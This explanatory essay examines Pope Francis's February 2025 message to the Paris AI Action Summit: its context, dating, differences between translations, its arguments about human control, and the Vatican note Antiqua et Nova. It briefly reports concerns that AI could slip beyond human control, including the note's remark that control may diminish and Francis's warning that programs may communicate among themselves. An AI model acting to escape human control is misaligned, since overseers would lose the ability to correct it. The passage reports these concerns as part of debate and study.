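# Pope Francis's message to the February 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

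## The Paris summit and how the message was sent

On 11 February 2025 the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, released a short written message from Pope Francis to French President Emmanuel Macron. Macron was hosting the AI Action Summit in Paris, a two-day meeting of governments, companies and researchers. In *Message of the Holy Father Francis*, Francis (2025) asked for real human control over the choices AI programs make and for a public-interest AI platform that would serve every nation. He also pointed out how much energy AI infrastructure consumes, and he hoped that later summits would look more closely at AI's effects on human relationships, information and education. The message is a diplomatic and moral text with no legal force, and Francis attached no budget, deadline or mechanism to its requests.

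### From Bletchley Park to Paris

Paris was the third summit in a series that the British government began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain and South Korea co-hosted the second in May 2024, as the law firm Akin Gump recounts in *France Hosts Third International AI Summit* (2025). The Bletchley meeting was small, with 29 governments and a handful of AI companies, and focused narrowly on the harm that the most capable AI models might do if people misused them or developers lost control of them. The governments signed a declaration acknowledging that such harm could be catastrophic. In Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks from their own models.

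France widened the guest list and the agenda. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came to the Grand Palais, among them trade unionists, artists and journalists. About 800 participants had been meeting in preparatory groups since the summer of 2024, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025). The ministry set out five themes: AI for public services, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Its three objectives for the summit were wide access to safe and independent AI, a smaller environmental footprint, and effective, inclusive governance. India co-chaired the summit. A forum for all participants took up 10 February, and heads of state and government met in plenary on 11 February.

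Catastrophic risk remained in this programme, but only as part of one theme, trust in AI. The governments at Bletchley had commissioned an international scientific report on the risks of general-purpose AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors published on 29 January 2025, before the Paris summit. AI for Good, the United Nations' AI platform, later described the report as "somewhat out of kilter" with a meeting that preferred "tools not rules". Table.Media's *AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) also reported on the opening day that new regulations were off the agenda, in contrast to earlier summits. That contrast is too strong, since Bletchley and Seoul had produced only voluntary declarations and pledges, and the main change was in the topics the hosts wanted to discuss.

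The summit's new subjects included work and energy. Dawn's *Paris summit grapples with real-world impact of AI* (2025) reported that Gilbert Houngbo, head of the International Labour Organization, told the audience on the first day that AI was so far mostly replacing people in clerical jobs, which women hold disproportionately. In their closing statement, available online in French from the Gendarmerie nationale, the participants recorded that they had discussed AI and energy at the summit in a multi-party format for the first time. The organisers also gave public-interest AI a practical aim, which Akin Gump summarises as building open public infrastructure for the AI sector worldwide.

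The summit's organisers had been preparing work on public-interest AI and energy for months before Francis signed the message, so on both points he was backing their existing plans. His demand for human control came from his own earlier speeches.

Not everyone in Paris shared the hosts' aims. On the day the Holy See released the message, US Vice President JD Vance said in a speech that building power plants and chip factories would win the AI future and "hand-wringing about safety" would not. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity because it had done too little about the risks. Francis's message fits neither complaint well. He praised the summit as "healthy politics" and wrote of AI as a threat to human dignity, but he did not mention the loss-of-control scenarios that had been a focus of the Bletchley summit.

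### Why the Holy See has a seat

Newspapers and lists of countries often use "Vatican" for both Vatican City and the Holy See. Vatican City is a state of less than half a square kilometre inside Rome, which Italy and the papacy created by treaty in 1929 so that the pope would have independent territory. The Holy See is the pope together with the departments, called dicasteries, through which he governs the Church. Other states treat the Holy See itself as a subject of international law, which means it can hold rights and duties, conclude treaties and exchange ambassadors. This standing does not depend on the territory. Between 1870, when Italian troops took Rome, and 1929, the popes ruled no recognised state but continued to send and receive diplomats.

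The Holy See has diplomatic relations with more than 180 states. It is a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Convention on the Rights of the Child, and since 1964 it has been a permanent observer at the United Nations, where its delegates can speak but not vote. They now routinely deal with AI. In May 2025, for example, the Holy See Mission (2025) addressed a forum in New York on the ethics of standardised uses of AI. When the Holy See and Vatican City State both take part in a meeting, officials distinguish between them. The Vatican City State website refers to a delegation of the Holy See and of the city's governorate at UN meetings on digital technology.

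Governments can invite the Holy See to a summit on the same footing as a state, and its representatives can join political declarations as a state's can. They joined the Paris summit's statement, which lists the Holy See as "Vatican" among the signatories. The Holy See had not signed the declaration at Bletchley.

By then the Holy See had been working on AI for five years. In February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body for bioethics, launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a voluntary pledge to principles such as transparency, inclusion and accountability. Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government signed it with the academy. Francis then devoted his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024 to AI. In June 2024 he spoke at a session on AI during the summit of the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies, in Puglia,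 in southern Italy. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) noted that no pope had attended a G7 before. Francis's message to the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025 also dealt with AI. A few days later, two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a doctrinal note comparing artificial and human intelligence.

Francis links his Paris message directly to the G7 visit, opening his argument to Macron by recalling "our meeting in Puglia", where he had stressed the need for human control. The phrase could mean either their private conversation or the joint session of the summit. The pope's schedule for that day included the conversation with Macron, along with talks with Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Justin Trudeau and the head of the International Monetary Fund (Holy See Press Office, 2024). At 14:55 Francis opened the joint session and gave his speech. The words he quotes to Macron come from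 that speech, in which he told the leaders that AI is "neither objective nor neutral", as Tulloch (2024) reported for Vatican News in *Pope to G7*. The passage on human control had therefore been public, and available to Macron, for eight months.

### Dates and language versions

The Holy See's press office issued the message in its daily bulletin on 11 February, the day of the leaders' plenary. The bulletin's English text is dated 7 February, the Friday before the summit, as are the French version, *Message de Sa Sainteté le Pape François* (2025), the Spanish, *Mensaje del Santo Padre Francisco al Presidente de la República Francesa* (2025), and the Portuguese, *Mensagem do Papa Francisco à Cimeira sobre a Inteligência Artificial* (2025).

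The exception is the English page in the Vatican's permanent online archive, *Message of the Holy Father to the President of Republic of France* (2025), which gives the date as 6 February. Its body matches the bulletin's English text word for word. The most likely explanation is an error in preparing the web page, so 7 February is the better date to cite for the signing. The date the message was sent is less certain. Lubov (2025), in *Pope to Paris Summit*, reported for Vatican News that Francis sent it on Tuesday 11 February. That may only be the day it was released, because a text signed on Friday 7 February could have reached Macron's office at the Élysée Palace at any point over the weekend.

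| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 June 2024 | Francis speaks at the G7 session on AI in Puglia |
| 28 January 2025 | Two dicasteries publish *Antiqua et Nova* |
| 7 February 2025 | Date on the message (6 February on the English archive page) |
| 10 February 2025 | The Paris summit opens with a forum for all participants |
| 11 February 2025 | Leaders meet in plenary; the Holy See releases the message |

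The archive has the message in English, Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese. The English, French, Spanish and Portuguese texts have no note on which language came first. The message is addressed to the French president and draws on two French philosophers, Blaise Pascal and Jacques Maritain, which suggests a French original. But in the French text, Francis recalls the "fourth anniversary" of the birth of Pascal, who was born in 1623, an error unlikely in a careful original. The English, Spanish and Portuguese versions correctly refer to the fourth centenary.

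The Spanish and Portuguese versions follow the French almost clause by clause. The English is freer, and in one place the difference affects the meaning of a request. In English, Francis hopes for a public-interest platform "so that every nation can find in artificial intelligence an instrument for its development", which makes the benefit to nations the platform's purpose. In the other three versions, he hopes that the summit will work towards a platform and, separately, that every nation will find in AI a tool against poverty and a protection for its culture and language. Only the English wording therefore supports the claim that Francis defined the platform's purpose.

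A smaller difference concerns the later summits. In the three Romance versions, Francis adds that these "should" follow up on the Paris meeting, while the English version has only "future Summits". The Romance wording makes the request a little firmer because it ties the study of AI's social effects to a continuing series of meetings.

### Who went to Paris, and whether anyone read the message aloud

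Archbishop Paul Gallagher and Bishop Paul Tighe represented the Holy See, according to a Catholic News Service report in the National Catholic Reporter (*Pope*, 2025). Gallagher was the Secretary for Relations with States, a position equivalent to foreign minister. Tighe was secretary of the Dicastery for Culture and Education, one of the two departments that had recently produced *Antiqua et Nova*, a document on AI.

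Accounts differ on what Tighe and Gallagher did there. A photo caption with the Catholic News Service story places Tighe at the far right of a panel on 10 February called "Harnessing AI for the Future of Work". *Pope Francis to Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), a Catholic News Agency story carried by the National Catholic Register, lists Gallagher as a guest speaker on the same panel. *UNI GS to AI Action Summit* (2025) lists neither man. It was posted on the day of the panel by the international trade union federation UNI Global Union, whose general secretary, Christy Hoffman, was one of the speakers. It gives the line-up as Hoffman, Houngbo, Guillaume Faury of Airbus and Denis Machuel of the staffing company Adecco, with Sana de Courcelles as moderator.

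The union federation probably knew best who shared the stage with its own leader, though its list may be incomplete, and photo captions can easily name the wrong session. This evidence is enough to say that Gallagher and Tighe attended the summit, but not that either of them sat on the panel about work.

The contemporary record does not support the claim, made in some descriptions of the event, that Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Secretary of State and the pope's most senior official, read the message to the summit. According to the bulletin, Francis "sent" the message to Macron under his own name. Lubov also writes that he sent it, and Catholic News Service calls it a written message. None of these sources mentions anyone reading it aloud, and Parolin does not appear in the Catholic News Service account of the delegation.

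The idea could have come from the message's wording. Francis greets "Mr President, Your Excellencies, Distinguished Participants" and closes by thanking everyone who contributed, as a speaker would, and someone may have read the text out in Paris without any reporter noting it. A similar event a few months later could also have caused confusion. Francis died in April 2025, and that July his successor, Leo XIV, greeted the AI for Good summit in Geneva through a message that Cardinal Parolin signed, *Message of the Holy Father, signed by the Cardinal Secretary of State* (Parolin, 2025). Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, the Holy See's permanent observer at the UN in Geneva, read it to the participants instead of Parolin, according to Vatican City State (2025).

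## What the message says, passage by passage

The English text of the message has fewer than a thousand words, and Francis builds much of it from quotations. He mainly quotes his own speeches and letters, but also two French philosophers and Pope John Paul II. Some of the quotations mean something different in the message than they did in their original context, and the translations differ in several places in ways that affect the meaning.

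### Human control

Francis begins by repeating his call for "proper human control" over the choices AI programs make. He warns that without such control, an "exciting" tool could show its "fearsome" side and threaten human dignity. In Catholic teaching, human dignity is the worth every person has regardless of abilities or achievements.

These phrases come from his speech in Puglia, *An exciting and fearsome tool* (Francis, 2024), which started from the idea that AI is a tool and that people have always used tools for good and ill. Our ancestors sharpened flints to cut hides for clothing and also to kill each other. Unlike a knife, which stays under the control of whoever holds it, AI can adapt by itself to a task and, if its designers allow it, make choices independently of the user.

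He then distinguished choosing from deciding. A machine makes a technical choice among several possibilities, using either fixed criteria or statistical inference. People can do this too, but "in their hearts" they can also decide, which takes practical judgement. Francis connected this ability with *phronesis*, the Greek philosophers' word for practical wisdom. He concluded that decisions, even urgent ones, must always remain with people.

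His main example was software that helps judges decide whether a prisoner may serve a sentence at home. The program predicts whether the prisoner will reoffend, and may base this on ethnic origin, education and credit rating. An unpaid parking fine from years earlier could count against someone. Francis objected that people keep developing and can surprise us, which the machine cannot take into account. If the judge simply follows the prediction, the software effectively determines the prisoner's future, even though a human signs the order.

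The example shows why Francis cares about the distinction, but not how widely it applies. A car's emergency brake has to act before the driver can decide anything, and few people would want it otherwise. Francis offered no way to tell which choices people can safely leave to a machine and which decisions they must keep, and the message to Macron does not either.

Francis asks in French for "contrôle significatif", and the Spanish text has "control significativo". Both mean "meaningful control", but the English text has "proper". "Meaningful human control" is a standard phrase in the international debate on autonomous weapons. Campaigners and diplomats have used it since about 2013 to argue that a person must have real influence over an attack. They have never agreed on a precise definition, but "meaningful" is meant to rule out control that exists only on paper, such as an operator approving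 every target a computer proposes without time to check it. "Proper" is vaguer, and a government could apply it to almost any routine supervision.

The link with weapons is explicit in the French text of the G7 speech. In *Un outil fascinant et redoutable*, Francis (2024) called for "contrôle humain significatif" over AI programs and, in the next paragraph, for the same kind of control over lethal autonomous weapons. The English translators wrote "proper" both times, so someone reading the speech or the message in English would probably miss the link.

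In the French and Spanish versions, Francis also asks for control over the "process" by which programs choose, while the English version mentions only the choices. Control over the process could cover the data and criteria that developers build in before a program produces any result.

### A world reduced to numbers

Francis next praises the political effort to defend humanity from a use of AI that could limit our view of the world to "realities expressible in numbers", a phrase also taken from the G7 speech. He fears this would exclude other forms of truth and impose uniform models of human life, society and culture.

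Francis gave two reasons for the warning there. First, an algorithm performs algebraic operations, so it can examine only what someone has put into numerical form. Second, he said, a generative AI program treats an idea as more valid the more often it finds that idea in its data, which strengthens the advantage of a dominant culture.

The argument from algebra is the weaker of the two. Computers also store poems, photographs and songs as numbers, so a program that works on numbers is not limited to things people usually measure. The argument from repetition does not depend on algebra. If most of the data comes from a few languages and countries, a program can reproduce their assumptions everywhere. Francis returns to this problem when he asks for data from every people.

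He had made a more careful version of the point about numbers a few months before the G7. In *Artificial Intelligence and Peace*, his message for the 2024 World Day of Peace, Francis (2023) described algorithmic predictions as "statistical approximations" and wrote that something in reality will always escape quantification. This is compatible with computers describing a great deal of human life, as long as nobody treats the description as complete.

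The warning is milder in the Paris message than it was at the G7 in Puglia. Francis told the G7 that the risk was inherent in AI's "fundamental design", but he writes to Macron that "a use of artificial intelligence" could have this effect. Governments can discourage or forbid a use, while a flaw in the basic design would call the whole technology into question, so the later wording better suits a letter of encouragement to a summit host. The Spanish text of this passage mistakenly omits the word for "realities", and the sentence no longer quite makes sense.

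### Algorithms and the heart

The most philosophical passage contrasts algorithms, which "can be used to manipulate and mislead", with the heart, which "can never deceive". Francis uses "heart" to mean the centre of a person, where the deepest feelings and decisions lie. He cites his October 2024 encyclical (a formal teaching letter) on the love of the heart of Jesus.

Francis (2024), in *Dilexit Nos*, mentioned algorithms in two places. In section 14, he wrote that the algorithms of the digital world show our thoughts and will to be more uniform than we had believed. He said both are easy to predict and therefore open to manipulation, but the heart is not. In section 20, he recalled using a fork to seal the edges of pies at home as a child, with a mother or grandmother, and said no algorithm could capture the nostalgia of that memory.

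The English message cites sections 14 to 20. The French and Spanish versions have "14.20", which most likely means sections 14 and 20, since only these two deal with algorithms or AI. The sections in between are about the heart's power to unify a person and make real relationships possible, which helps explain what Francis means by the word.

*Dilexit Nos* does not present the heart as infallible, and neither section 14 nor section 20 supports the claim that it can never deceive. In section 14, Francis wrote that other people cannot easily predict or manipulate the heart, which does not mean that it is always truthful. The best support for the claim is in section 5, which the message does not cite, where Francis called the heart "the locus of sincerity, where deceit and disguise have no place". But in the next section he quoted the prophet Jeremiah, who called the heart "devious above all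 else", and added that dishonesty can "harm and pervert" it. In section 30 he called our hearts "frail and wounded".

The French and Spanish wording is easier to defend. In French the heart "ne pourra jamais le tromper", and in Spanish it "nunca podrá engañarlo", both meaning that it can never deceive the person it belongs to. The claim is then that what people feel and want at the deepest level is a reliable guide to who they are. This allows that people may lie to others or misunderstand their own hearts, and Francis wrote in *Dilexit Nos* that the deepest part of us is also the least known.

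Even this narrower claim is close to being true by definition. Francis defines the heart as the seat of our "most authentic sentiments", so we can attribute any feeling that misleads us to something shallower. This gives little practical help to someone whose anger or longing has been stirred up over months by a recommendation algorithm, because those feelings may seem authentic to that person. In his World Day of Peace message, Francis had himself treated the heart as open to influence, fearing that violent uses of advanced technology could make it ever more "artificial".

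Francis invokes Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician and philosopher to whom he had devoted an apostolic letter in 2023, as a defender of the heart. He asks the summit to remember that only the human heart "can reveal the meaning of our existence". In the French and Spanish versions, the meaning of a person's existence *comes from* the heart. The English is closer to Francis's teaching in *Dilexit Nos* that hearts are not self-sufficient and need God's love.

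The English version also adds a precise reference to Pascal's *Pensées*, fragment 418 in Louis Lafuma's edition. That fragment contains Pascal's wager, the argument that betting on God's existence is reasonable because the possible gain is infinite. His line that the heart has its reasons, which reason does not know, is Lafuma 423. Editors have numbered Pascal's notes differently, and Philippe Sellier's edition, which the message also cites, groups both passages under number 680. This may explain the odd choice of fragment.

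Pascal's view is less one-sided than the message suggests. He valued the heart without treating reason as a lesser part of the person. In *Reflexions sur l'intelligence*, the philosopher Thomas De Koninck quotes him as writing that all human dignity consists in thought.

Francis asks the summit to "take as a given" a maxim from the twentieth-century Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain, "L'amour vaut plus que l'intelligence" ("love is worth more than intelligence"). He cites Maritain's *Réflexions sur l'intelligence et sur sa vie propre* (1938), but a French library catalogue lists the 1938 printing as the fourth edition, so the book first appeared earlier. The University of Notre Dame's *Jacques Maritain*, a page of quotations, has a nearly identical sentence from a different book, *Art and Scholasticism*, in which Maritain credits the idea to Christianity. He may well have used it in both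 books.

Maritain spent much of his career defending the intellect, and De Koninck quotes him as saying that intelligence is what makes human beings most truly human. By intelligence Maritain meant the power to grasp what things are, as distinct from reasoning that only works on words. De Koninck illustrates the difference with Aristotle's example of a person blind from birth, who can draw valid conclusions about colours but has no thought of colour behind the words. The maxim therefore ranks love above something that Maritain placed far above calculation. Francis does not explain this, and a reader who takes "intelligence" to mean what AI has would see a much simpler contrast with love.

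### Healthy politics and the common good

Francis then praises the participants' efforts as an example of "healthy politics" because they place new technology within a larger project that seeks the common good. In Catholic teaching, the common good means the social conditions that let people and groups reach their fulfilment. He supports this praise with a line from section 191 of *Laudato Si'*, his 2015 encyclical on the environment, about directing human creativity "along new channels" without stifling it.

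In that section of the encyclical, Francis was answering people who accuse environmentalists of blocking progress. He argued that producing and consuming less can sometimes lead to another form of progress. This argument for slowing down does not appear in the message, so someone who knows only the Paris text could take the line as general encouragement for innovation.

Francis had already used the quotation in June 2024, when he spoke to the G7 leaders in Puglia. It comes from a longer passage on politics in *Fratelli Tutti*, his 2020 encyclical on social friendship. There he argued that world society has grave structural faults, and that only a healthy politics involving many different sectors and skills can oversee the necessary reforms. He told the G7 leaders that everyone should use AI well, but that politics had to create the conditions for this. In February 2025, before the Paris summit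 had produced any result, he congratulated governments on the healthy politics he had demanded of them in Puglia.

This passage also suggests that the French text of the message may be a translation, perhaps from Italian. For the line about new channels, the published French version of the G7 speech has "orienter cette énergie vers des voies nouvelles", while the French message has "canaliser cette énergie de façon nouvelle". The phrase on human control differs from the published speech in a similar way. Someone drafting in French would probably have copied the existing translations. The evidence is not conclusive, because the French warning about numbers follows the published speech almost exactly.

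### Ecology and energy

Francis gives the environment one sentence in the English text. He believes AI can become a powerful tool for scientists working together on ways to protect the earth, "our common home", and adds that they should not overlook how much energy AI infrastructure consumes. On this point he cites no earlier document, gives no figures, and asks for no specific measures, such as public reporting of electricity use or a limit on it.

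The grammar differs slightly between versions. In English, the warning applies to the scientists who are looking for solutions. In French and Spanish, it is a separate remark and reads as a general reservation about AI. The French wording is clumsy because it literally describes the energy consumption of AI infrastructure as highly energy-consuming. The Spanish text avoids the repetition with "muy elevado" (very high).

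### The poor, the platform and the data

The passage on poorer countries contains the message's most concrete request. Francis begins by quoting his World Day of Peace message, in which he asked that debates about regulating AI take account of "the voices of all stakeholders", including the poor and the powerless. He then says he trusts that the Paris summit will work to create a public-interest AI platform, a shared body to fund and supply data, tools and skills for such AI. He wants every nation to be able to use AI to develop, fight poverty, and protect its cultures and languages.

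In the last step of his argument, Francis writes that "only in this way" will every people be able to contribute to the data that AI uses, so that AI reflects humanity's real diversity. This is his practical answer to the fear of uniform models. He had told the G7 that the quality of an AI program's answers depends on its data and how people structure it. If a language hardly appears in that data, programs will tend to handle it badly, and its speakers will have to rely on tools others built around other languages and ways of life.

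The word "only" is too strong, because speakers of a language can collect recordings and texts without an international platform. A platform could still pay for work that small communities cannot afford and make the results available to everyone.

The quotation about stakeholders is also about having a voice in making rules, while the platform is about access to technology and helping to supply data. A people could contribute thousands of hours of recorded speech and still have no say in who uses the recordings and no share in the profits. Francis does not say who should own the data or govern the platform, though the platform's value to poor countries would depend on both.

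### What later summits should study

Francis next recommends *Antiqua et Nova*, which he says deals with several questions on the Paris agenda and others that particularly concern him. He then says he hopes future summits will examine in more detail the social effects of AI on human relationships, information and education.

He does not describe these effects in the message, but he had discussed all three before. On relationships, he warned the G7 about chatbots that converse and form close bonds with people. Such programs can be pleasant and reassuring because their makers design them to respond to each user's needs. He thought people looking for stable companionship might forget that AI is not another human being. On information, he wrote in the World Day of Peace message about systems that "hallucinate", producing plausible statements with no basis, and about the use of AI in disinformation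 campaigns.

Francis told the G7 that students used AI disproportionately when preparing papers and often understood it better than their teachers. He argued that if they only repeat what a program gives them, they lose the chance for real reflection. In the World Day of Peace message, he said that education about AI should aim above all to promote critical thinking in users of all ages.

Researchers would need to follow children or chatbot users for years to learn how AI affects their friendships or their ability to judge evidence, so these subjects suit long studies better than a two-day summit. Francis's request is therefore most useful if governments treat it as a call for research between summits, though he does not put it that way.

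### The closing test

Francis ends with a question from John Paul II's first encyclical, *Redemptor Hominis* (1979). He writes that the fundamental issue is whether people are becoming "truly better" amid technological advances: more spiritually mature, more aware of their dignity, more responsible and more open to others, especially the neediest.

John Paul II asked the question in a section on what modern people fear. According to the Vatican's English text, he wrote that they feared that what they make, especially the products of their genius, could turn against them and even cause "unimaginable self-destruction". He argued that morals and ethics needed to develop as much as technology, but that ethics always seemed to lag behind. He accepted that progress makes life more human in various ways, but doubted whether the people who benefit from it become better themselves.

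Francis leaves out the fear of self-destruction and the end of the question, where John Paul II asked whether people were becoming "readier to give and to aid all". Those last words would have suited his request that rich countries share AI with poor ones, though he may only have wanted to keep the quotation short.

No government could measure its progress against John Paul II's test, and Francis does not suggest that any should try. The test can still affect a policy debate, because by its standard higher output or better health is not enough on its own. A system that made workers far more productive but less responsible for what they did would fail, even if it met every economic goal.

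### What Francis left out

Weapons are the most surprising omission. Francis quotes to Macron what he had told the G7 leaders about human control, but leaves out his most forceful application of that principle, which came immediately afterwards. He had told them that it was urgent to reconsider lethal autonomous weapons and "ultimately ban their use", and that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

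He also does not mention superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in almost every field. He had come closest to the subject in Puglia, where he said that neither users nor programmers would fully control whether advanced AI was used well, and that programs would very likely soon communicate directly with each other to improve their performance. The message includes neither point, although both bear directly on his demand for human control.

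Francis describes the platform he requests in Paris as a means of development and says nothing about it supervising companies. He also names no regulator and proposes no new one. In his earlier World Day of Peace message, he had written that it was not enough to presume that developers would act ethically, and he wanted governments and others to strengthen or create bodies to examine the ethical issues and protect people's rights.

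Finally, the Paris message does not repeat Francis's earlier call for a treaty. It quotes the sentence about stakeholders from the World Day of Peace message, citing section 8. That section deals with international law, and one paragraph before the quoted sentence, Francis urged the nations of the world to adopt "a binding international treaty" to regulate the development and use of AI, so as to prevent harmful practices and encourage good ones.

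Francis gave no reason for not repeating his call for new regulation. Regulation of that kind was not on the summit's agenda, and he may well have avoided raising it because he was writing to congratulate the host. He never withdrew the call in the message, and his citation leads directly to the section that contains it, so the omission does not show that he had changed his mind.

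## Antiqua et Nova, the doctrinal note the message points to

Francis referred the leaders in Paris to *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) for more of his thinking on AI. Two Vatican dicasteries had published the document two weeks before the summit ended. It has 117 numbered paragraphs and more than 200 footnotes. Its Latin title means "ancient and new" and comes from the opening sentence, which alludes to a verse in Matthew's Gospel. The first half explains how human intelligence differs from AI, and the second half applies this distinction to subjects from schools to weapons.

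### Who wrote it and what authority it has

The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, which looks after Catholic teaching, wrote the note with the Dicastery for Culture and Education. The heads of the two departments, Cardinals Víctor Manuel Fernández and José Tolentino de Mendonça, signed it, along with a secretary from each, Armando Matteo and Paul Tighe. Francis approved the text at an audience on 14 January 2025 and ordered its publication. It is dated 28 January, the feast of Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian whose account of the mind the dicasteries follow.

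*Antiqua et Nova* is addressed chiefly to people who pass on the faith, such as parents, teachers, pastors and bishops, but is also meant for a wider public (paragraph 5). Tighe told Watkins (2025), in *Bishop Tighe*, that bishops visiting Rome had been asking for guidance and that the arrival of ChatGPT had made the subject urgent. He called the document "not the final word".

A note ranks below an encyclical, which a pope issues in his own name. Catholic World Report's *AI, the Technocratic Paradigm, and Integral Human Fulfillment* (2025) describes *Antiqua et Nova* as a joint work of two dicasteries with general papal approval. Under the 1990 instruction *Donum Veritatis*, texts from the doctrinal department that the pope expressly approves share in his ordinary magisterium, his everyday teaching authority, which is not infallible. Fernández claimed this status for a later note about the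 Virgin Mary, which Leo XIV had approved in much the same way, according to a report on the US bishops' website, *Mary, mother of Jesus and all believers, is not co-redeemer, Vatican says* (USCCB, 2025). The same reasoning very probably applies to *Antiqua et Nova*.

Catholics owe the note's teaching serious respect, but governments and companies have no duty to follow it. Catholics can dispute its descriptions of how AI systems work, though, as freely as anyone else. *AI and the Vatican*, a commentary on the note, points out that the doctrinal department usually publishes notes to correct errors or reaffirm contested teaching, but published this one mainly to help believers and non-believers orient themselves.

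### Intelligence as a faculty of the whole person

In paragraph 7, the dicasteries quote the computer scientist John McCarthy, who in the 1950s defined the problem of AI as making a machine behave in ways people would call intelligent in a human. The Turing test works on the same principle, since a machine passes if a person cannot tell its behaviour from a human's. The dicasteries object in paragraphs 10 to 12 that this defines intelligence by performance alone, regardless of how the machine produces its answers. They argue that human intelligence is a faculty of the whole person. They conclude that AI can perform sophisticated tasks but cannot think, though in a footnote they accept the word "thinking" for machines if it means calculation.

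In paragraph 14, *Antiqua et Nova* describes human intelligence using Aquinas's distinction between *ratio*, reasoning step by step towards a judgement, and *intellectus*, the direct grasp of a truth. A student uses *ratio* to check a proof line by line, and *intellectus* when suddenly seeing why the theorem has to be true. Aquinas regarded them as two ways a single intelligence works.

Antiqua et Nova also teaches that human intelligence needs a body. According to paragraphs 16 and 17, body and soul form one nature, and although the soul reaches beyond the material world, people cannot normally know anything without their bodies. Paragraphs 18 to 20 add that intelligence needs relationships, because people learn with and through others and, in Christian belief, God made them for communion with him and with each other. The examples of intelligence in paragraph 27 include a craftsman who sees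 a form in raw material that nobody else can see, and a friend who knows the right thing to say.

Antiqua et Nova describes AI as a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it (paragraph 35). The dicasteries insist on this distinction for a moral reason. If people treat AI and human intelligence as nearly equivalent, they may start to value each other for the work they can do. That would disadvantage the unborn, the unconscious, and old people who are suffering (paragraph 34).

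That is a reasonable fear about how people behave, but it does not follow from the definition. An engineer can measure a program's intelligence by its results and still believe that a patient in a coma has the same worth as anyone else. The teaching on dignity also does not require AI to have limits, because if a person's worth never depended on ability, a more able machine cannot reduce it.

### Who has to answer for what AI does

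The dicasteries derive a rule about responsibility from this account of the person. They write in paragraph 39 that only humans are moral agents, because only humans can choose freely, accept the consequences and listen to conscience. It must therefore be possible to identify who is responsible for what an AI system does. Paragraph 44 leaves ultimate responsibility with the people who make decisions using AI and requires accountability at every stage. In paragraph 46, the dicasteries hold users responsible for the power they hand over to AI and call for regulation to keep companies and other legal bodies accountable too.

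Antiqua et Nova admits that although people set the goals of AI systems, their ability to control them "may effectively diminish" as the systems become better at learning independently (paragraph 45). This makes the rule harder to defend, because people normally blame someone for an outcome only if that person could have foreseen or prevented it. A hospital manager may be able to do neither with a system whose own developers do not understand how it works. The dicasteries' best answer is that the manager chose to rely on the system. This holds when the manager had a real alternative and knew the risks, but it is much weaker for a junior employee whose hospital has made the system compulsory.

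Leo XIV adopted the note's idea of shared responsibility in his July 2025 message to the AI for Good summit. The message, as quoted in Catholic News Agency's *AI developers, users share responsibility to promote good of humanity* (2025), repeats the first sentence of paragraph 46 almost word for word.

### The note beside the message

The dicasteries had just described the three effects of AI that Francis wanted later summits to study, those on human relationships, information and education.

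Antiqua et Nova accepts that AI can help people connect, but warns that it could also leave some of them isolated. A program can write a sympathetic reply, but the note argues that real empathy means recognising another person as unique and understanding even their silences (paragraph 61). The note's most specific warning is about children, who could get used to treating people as they treat a chatbot and come to see teachers as mere "dispensers of information". It also asks everyone to avoid presenting AI as a person, and calls doing so to commit fraud a grave ethical violation.

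Antiqua et Nova centres its section on education on the teacher, whose physical presence it considers irreplaceable. It welcomes AI within the relationship between teacher and student for tailored help and quick feedback, especially where schools are short of resources. It objects to programs that simply hand over answers, and it calls for students and researchers to be open about using AI.

Antiqua et Nova distinguishes the false information that an AI program can produce without anyone intending it from deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of someone), which people usually make to mislead or do harm. Once deepfakes are common, people may stop believing even genuine recordings. The dicasteries call for careful regulation and ask everyone to check what they share.

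*Antiqua et Nova* gives no figures for how often these harms occur or how serious they are, so Francis had good reason to ask for more detailed study.

| Subject | Paragraphs in the note | Treatment in the message |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated power | 53, 64 | None |
| Human relationships | 56–63 | Named for later summits |
| Work | 66–70 | None |
| Healthcare | 71–76 | None |
| Education | 77–84 | Named for later summits |
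| Misinformation | 85–89 | Named for later summits, as "information" |
| Privacy and surveillance | 90–94 | None |
| Environment | 95–97 | One sentence, which mentions energy use |
| War | 98–103 | None |

Antiqua et Nova is blunter about companies than Francis is in his message. In paragraph 53, it warns that a few powerful firms control the main AI applications and could use them for their own gain or to steer public opinion. Paragraph 64 adds that these firms might keep most of the value AI creates, leaving little for the businesses that use it. Francis does not mention the firms in his message, though a public-interest platform of the kind he requested could give poorer countries an alternative to them.

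The omission of work is stranger, because work was one of the summit's five themes. *Antiqua et Nova* accepts that AI can make people more productive and create jobs, but says it often forces workers to keep up with machines, takes away their skills and puts them under automated surveillance. In paragraph 70, it rejects the goal of steadily replacing human work.

On the environment, Francis repeats only the note's point about energy. *Antiqua et Nova* also mentions water and carbon emissions, and criticises the term "the cloud" for making people forget that data sits on physical machines.

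In its section on war, *Antiqua et Nova* repeats Francis's call to ban the use of lethal autonomous weapons, then goes further than he did at the G7. Paragraph 101 reports that some researchers fear AI could threaten the survival of humanity, and says this danger "demands serious attention". The dicasteries consider deliberate misuse by people more pressing. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) credits the note with discussing catastrophic risk and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, and criticizes Leo's 2026 encyclical on AI for discussing neither. But the note raises the danger as part of its discussion of weapons, and never connects it with the remark in paragraph 45 about losing control, which is closer to what many of those researchers worry about.

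Paragraph 109 of *Antiqua et Nova* also contains John Paul II's question from the end of Francis's message, including the closing words that Francis left out.

### Criticisms and replies

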